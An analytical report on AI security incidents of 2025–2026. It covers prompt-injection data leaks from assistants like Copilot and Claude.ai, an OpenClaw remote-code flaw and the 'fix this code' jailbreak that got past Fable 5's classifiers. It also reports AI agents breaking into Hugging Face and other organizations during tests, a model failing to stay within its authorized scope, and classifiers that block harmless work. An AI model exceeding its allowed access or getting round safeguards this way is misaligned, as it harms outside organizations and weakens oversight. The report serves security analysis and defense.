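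However, many other companies made comparable mistakes. A separate SecurityWeek article reports that OX's work led to more than 30 accepted disclosures and more than 10 patches for high or critical vulnerabilities, while the design stayed the same. If so many developers get a feature wrong, changing the kits would probably prevent more harm than more individual repairs. OX proposed, among other things, requiring developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before the software would run such commands. Developers who need the flexibility could keep it, and the rest would get a safer default, the kind of change that eventually made SQL injection rare.

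Other vendors have given similar answers. Willison cites a researcher who said Google had marked his report of a leak in Antigravity, its coding tool, as intended behavior. Google also listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as known issues that it was working to fix. Researchers couldn't earn a reward for reporting either intended behavior or known issues.

### OpenClaw

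OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant on the user's own computer. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reports that by February 1, 2026, more than 100,000 developers trusted it with access including their messaging apps and unrestricted control of their computers. Its popularity had grown faster than outside scrutiny of its code.

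The flaw was in the web page from which users control the agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), a link could set which gateway (the program that runs the agent) the page connected to. The page connected immediately and sent a stored token, which works like a password. This presumably saved users from entering the connection details themselves, but it also let an attacker collect the token by getting a user to click a link that set the attacker's server as the gateway.

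With the token, the attacker could change the agent's safety settings and then run commands on the user's computer. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, even users who had restricted OpenClaw to connections from their own machine were vulnerable, because their browser made the connection to the attacker.

The flaw was an ordinary web programming error, like the missing mailbox check, and attackers could exploit it without fooling a language model. It was serious because the agent could do so much. The security firm depthfirst found part of the problem with its auditing system, and one of its researchers combined it with a second weakness. The CVE record, copied in yack.one's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), also links to an account by another firm, Ethiack, so two groups may have found the flaw independently.

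Hive Pro's *One Click to Compromise* dates the first disclosure to January 26, 2026. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, released a corrected version on January 30, four days later if Hive Pro's date is right. The flaw received a CVE with a score of 8.8, and Steinberger explained the cause in a public advisory. But attack code was already public, and each user still had to install the new version. Hive Pro also advised replacing any passwords and keys the flaw might have exposed.

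The new version fixed the flaw but didn't reduce the agent's broad access, so the next flaw could do as much damage. Luz mentions that Oasis had separately shown how to take over OpenClaw. VulnCheck later listed OpenClaw among the AI products that attackers had exploited.

### Access, instructions and ways out

All five products had access that reduced their users' work. Copilot would be much less useful if it couldn't read email, and people installed OpenClaw because it could control their computers. Every case except the OpenClaw attack also depended on the model treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

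A system can leak private data to an attacker if it has access to that data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, and he thinks the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove.

These cases suggest that even this is difficult, because data often left through an address the vendor trusted. Microsoft had approved a Teams service, and Anthropic had approved its own programming interface. Willison describes two more examples. Superhuman, an email assistant, allowed images from a Google address where anyone can create a form that records what it receives. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had approved a web domain and let it expire, so researchers could register it.

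In most of these cases, the vendor trusted the owner of the address but also needed to check whether a stranger could receive data there. Salesforce corrected its list, then stopped its agent from producing links to any untrusted address. The second step protects against many more attacks than removing the expired domain does.

Somewhat surprisingly, the fastest known repair was to OpenClaw, which users had to update themselves, rather than to a hosted product. Steinberger only had to correct a programming error, while Microsoft needed five months to find a repair that worked.

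### The argument over quiet repair

A vendor that repairs a hosted product has some reasons not to tell customers. They have no update to install, and security teams already receive tens of thousands of CVEs a year. Reading a notice that requires no action takes time they could spend on a flaw they do have to fix. Publishing details may also help attackers try the same trick on other products.

The case against quiet repair is that customers need to know they were vulnerable before the fix. A law firm that used Copilot in the spring of 2025, for example, might have to decide whether to warn its clients, whether to search its mailboxes for suspicious messages, and whether to give Copilot access to client files at all. If Microsoft had said nothing, the firm wouldn't have known it had these decisions to make. Customers who never hear about repairs also can't use them to compare vendors.

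Microsoft chose to disclose vulnerabilities in its cloud services in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), but its EchoLeak notice shows how little a CVE can contain. Microsoft described the flaw in one sentence and said nobody had exploited it. Ravia thought it very likely that organizations using Copilot had been at risk, and their administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. The law firm could learn more from Ravia's report, which describes the email in enough detail to search for similar ones.

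A better notice would say on what dates customers were exposed, what data an attacker could have reached, and how the vendor checked for attacks. Vendors could publish all of this after the repair without releasing a working attack. The argument for silence is strongest when other products still have the same weakness, but their makers also need the warning. Gruss hoped that disclosing EchoLeak would prompt other vendors to look for similar flaws.

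### What published cases leave out

These cases can't show how often similar attacks fail or what share of AI products are vulnerable, because finders publish the attacks that work, and Ravia, Luz and Rehberger give no overall success rates. Rehberger does say that his attack worked on the first try, then failed for a long time until he surrounded the harmful code with harmless code.

Other cases go unreported because vendors don't disclose them. Anthropic refused Paul a bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself. If he hadn't told anyone, the public might never have heard of the flaw or its repair. Flaws that vendors find and fix within a day probably seldom become case reports, so the repair times below may be longer than is typical. On the other hand, researchers may still be keeping quiet about flaws that vendors have spent a year trying to fix.

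The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence. For hosted products, usually only the vendor has the records that could reveal an attack, and customers can't check how thoroughly it searched them. The gaps in the table are mostly for hosted products, while OpenClaw, which anyone can download and inspect, has one of the most complete entries.

| Case | Finder | Time from report to repair | CVE | What the repair closed |
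|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | About 5 months | CVE-2025-32711 | The reported routes, but similar leaks followed |
| Gemini calendar invitation | Miggo Security | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Claude.ai: hidden text in links | Oasis | Unknown, but fixed by March 18, 2026 | None known | That route |
| Claude.ai: uploads to an attacker's account | Rehberger, then PromptArmor and Oasis | Unrepaired after 144 days | None known | No complete repair by March 18, 2026 |
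| Claude.ai: redirects | Oasis | Unrepaired at publication | None known | No complete repair by March 18, 2026 |
| Model Context Protocol | OX Security | Design not changed | None known for the design | More than 10 serious flaws in individual products |
| OpenClaw | depthfirst, possibly also Ethiack | 4 days, by Hive Pro's date | CVE-2026-25253 | That error, but not the agent's broad access |

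## Events of 2026 that changed developers' security priorities

In all of those cases, the vendor decided how quickly to fix its product. In June 2026 the US government largely made that decision for Anthropic, which withdrew its newest model from every customer three days after launch because of a jailbreak. Later that summer, AI models under test broke into other organizations' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work to tighten security. A company gives up more by moving staff and delaying projects than by writing a policy, so these changes are better evidence of its priorities. The companies' reasons for making them are harder to establish.

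### The Fable 5 suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. On June 9 Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

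Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch the company transferred staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. It also set Fable's safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

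Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards within days. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but when asked to "fix this code," it wrote patches, which required finding the vulnerabilities. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

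Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

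The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that evening. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including those it employed, access to the models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

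### How dangerous was the bypass?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that night, Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. It called the bypass narrow and said that recalling models for such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

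Anthropic ran those tests itself while it was losing sales of its best public model and preparing to list its shares. Moussouris agreed with Anthropic after reading Amazon's report, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that the letter named several other models that could review code similarly. The signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

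The tests show that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but not what Fable would have done if asked to fix code with vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but doesn't say whether it tried the technique on harder code.

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. This position is more reasonable than Anthropic's tests make it look, because Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public, and only the safeguards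 kept Fable's users from unrestricted access to the same underlying model.

But the two sides disagree about the warning Anthropic received. The official described hours of talks early on Friday, while Anthropic's source said the deadline came without details of the threat. Other disputes may also have affected the decision. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The jailbreak may have given officials an opportunity to do what they already wanted to do.

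Amazon has said the least, with a spokesperson saying only that governments often ask the company about security risks. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. When Fable returned, Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. She praised the new safeguards and did not mention the June report. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Fable to its own customers, so it too lost money from the suspension, which makes a purely commercial motive for the warning less likely.

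### A repair that also blocks defenders

Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government withdrew the export controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as basing the decision on the risks the models "now presented." Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

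It had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how often a researcher would succeed with a different request that had the same effect.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but does not give a number, although it had published refusal rates for its earlier classifiers. The number matters because the main objection to the fix is its effect on ordinary programmers.

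In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and now get a weaker model whenever the filter misjudges their work, while attackers can use other models. She had predicted that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed." She was wrong if blocking one technique counts as a fix, but right if a fix must tell attackers from defenders, because both can type the same three words.

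Anthropic's own rules partly support her. Its later description of Fable's safeguards lists fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as a benign use that its classifiers are not meant to block. Much of what Fable did in Amazon's test falls into that category. Anthropic therefore seems to have blocked the technique mainly to satisfy the government and resume selling its model, and only secondarily because it thought the technique was dangerous.

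### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common standard for judging the bypass. Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | Experts work much faster, or novices get expert results |
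| Breadth | Works for a single vulnerability | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

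The final level may be higher than the provisional one but never lower. Anthropic could raise it if, for example, the jailbreak had produced a critical vulnerability in widely used software, no fix was likely soon, or the jailbreak became worse when combined with others. This rule partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers have a reason to understate severity. But a developer still assigns the first four scores and can end the process by finding no capability gain.

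The scale would probably not have settled the argument in June. "Fix this code" is now public, so it would get the full score for discoverability. But if weaker models can do everything it makes Fable do, as Anthropic says, its capability gain is zero and so is its level. Officials who thought Fable was far more capable than other models would have disputed the capability gain score. Both sides would still have known that they had to test whether weaker models could do the same things.

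Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which many programs use to record events. Log4Shell became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as severe. Getting a model to find Log4Shell today gives attackers no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this drop, since the two cases are separate assessments made at different times.

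### Can a moving baseline hide growing risk?

One objection is that small gains can add up. Suppose each of ten successive jailbreaks lets attackers find 20 percent more vulnerabilities per month than the best tools then available (an invented figure), and each soon becomes an ordinary tool. After the tenth, attackers can find about six times as many per month as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Yet each jailbreak might get a low score, because it is assessed against a baseline that includes the earlier ones.

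The baseline also depends on what other companies release. If one developer releases a model with no safeguards that can find a certain kind of vulnerability, jailbreaks that unlock the same ability in every other model may drop to CJS-0. The developers of those models would then have less reason to fix the jailbreaks.

Even so, a moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. If every scanner finds Log4Shell, Anthropic can't protect anyone by stopping Claude from finding it, and engineers who spend a week on that have less time for more serious jailbreaks. The objection is much stronger if a developer uses the scale to describe overall risk. A company could truthfully announce that it had received no reports of a jailbreak above CJS-1 all year, even though attackers using AI had become far more capable.

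0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* raises a jailbreak's score when it affects more vendors' models, whereas Anthropic's scale lowers the score when there is evidence that other models do the same thing. Up to 2.5 of 0DIN's 10 points depend on the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and another 1.5 depend on the share of models. A jailbreak that works on models from one of five vendors gets 0.5 of those 2.5 points. 0DIN's method is more useful to a coordinator who has to decide how many companies to warn, while Anthropic's is more useful to one company deciding how fast to act.

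Neither measures the total danger over time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that two US agencies meet monthly with model developers to track the balance between attack and defense, and that the government collect and grade jailbreak reports in one place. An easier addition would be to score each jailbreak twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools of a fixed date, such as January 2026. The first score would set repair priorities, and the second would show how much attackers had progressed since that date.

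### The reporting program

When Fable returned, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for people who find cyber jailbreaks in it. The company said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to begin preliminary repairs as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Neither of its two announcements gives response times for less severe jailbreaks or mentions payment.

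The new program accepts a wider range of findings than Anthropic's older jailbreak bounty, which is only for universal jailbreaks. But in the older program, Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the classifiers in place, so they don't risk their own accounts or pay for thousands of attempts.

The new program covers only cyber jailbreaks, which narrows it considerably. Anthropic's description of its cyber classifiers excludes fraud and scams that don't involve malicious software, so a jailbreak that produces a fake bank letter presumably doesn't count. It also excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its standing instructions, because Anthropic publishes those.

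### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its agents had likely carried out the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier.

OpenAI says it immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. The company says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

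A second reason to pause came on August 7, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest cyber risk level in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold later in August. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

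Anthropic disclosed similar trouble in July. Its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted cyber tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Those engineers would otherwise have been building features, so the move is the clearest case of a developer choosing security over new features.

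Most of this effort was meant to stop models from attacking outsiders during training and testing, which is a different problem from protecting a finished product against attack. For example, a sealed test environment doesn't help an email assistant ignore a stranger's instructions. Customers may benefit more from the 150 engineers, depending on which products those engineers work on.

### What caused the changes

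Harm explains the pauses best, since OpenAI stopped running models in its clusters immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, before any law required it. OpenAI's own rules also mattered, because the possible critical rating led to stricter requirements for Astra even though nobody had reported an attack by Astra. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also describes efforts by US lawmakers to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Without the intrusion, OpenAI might still have tightened its controls, but probably later.

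Government action best explains Fable's new classifier. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, and maintained throughout that this one was minor, but it still built the classifier within 18 days. The government also influenced at least one competitor, OpenAI, which agreed in June to limit the first release of three GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials. Moussouris expects other US developers to make their filters too strict as well, so that the government doesn't single them out. If she is right, developers will focus on whatever alarms officials, which may not be what endangers customers most.

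Anthropic doubled Fable's safeguards team before the suspension and the summer's disclosures. It wanted to sell the model but considered it too dangerous to release without safeguards. This is an exception to the economic models in which vendors ship first and secure later. Anthropic expected the government, journalists and security researchers to examine Fable closely, while a small company reselling an email assistant can expect no such scrutiny.

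Direct evidence about customers mostly shows them pushing for fewer restrictions. Many of Fable's users complained that its safeguards were too broad. Anthropic also required that customer data be kept for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said this had real drawbacks with customers. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division later built a system that lets some customers use such models while keeping the data in a cloud environment they control.

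Biology researchers had similar objections, and Anthropic later adjusted Fable's biology classifier to give them wider access. Anthropic's own assessment was that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Wider access may well be right, since blocking medical research also does harm. But the people asking for looser filters are paying customers, and the possible victims of a weapon have no say in the decision.

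### Did release schedules still come first?

Anthropic kept releasing models during these months. According to Amazon, Claude Sonnet 5 became available through its cloud on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls, and Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, the day after Anthropic announced its pauses and staff moves. Amazon had added three more by October 7, for a total of six new models in just over three months.

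These dates show that moving 150 engineers didn't stop Anthropic from releasing new models every few weeks. That doesn't prove the company put speed first, because it had presumably trained most of these models before the pauses, so any delay might appear only in later ones. We also don't know what it had originally planned.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* suggests that the release of Fable was inevitable, because a company about to list its shares would not keep its most capable model off the market indefinitely. This is an analyst's opinion, but it fits the order of events, since Anthropic strengthened the safeguards to make a public release possible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as the earlier Mythos Preview.

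OpenAI said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government. The version for everyone else has safeguards that may block harmless tasks by mistake, even ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Still, the first customers got Astra in early September, less than a month after OpenAI warned that it might be critical.

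OpenAI took a bigger step later that month. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A delay of a few weeks can leave a product schedule mostly unchanged, but shelving a finished model means giving up its income while competitors keep selling theirs.
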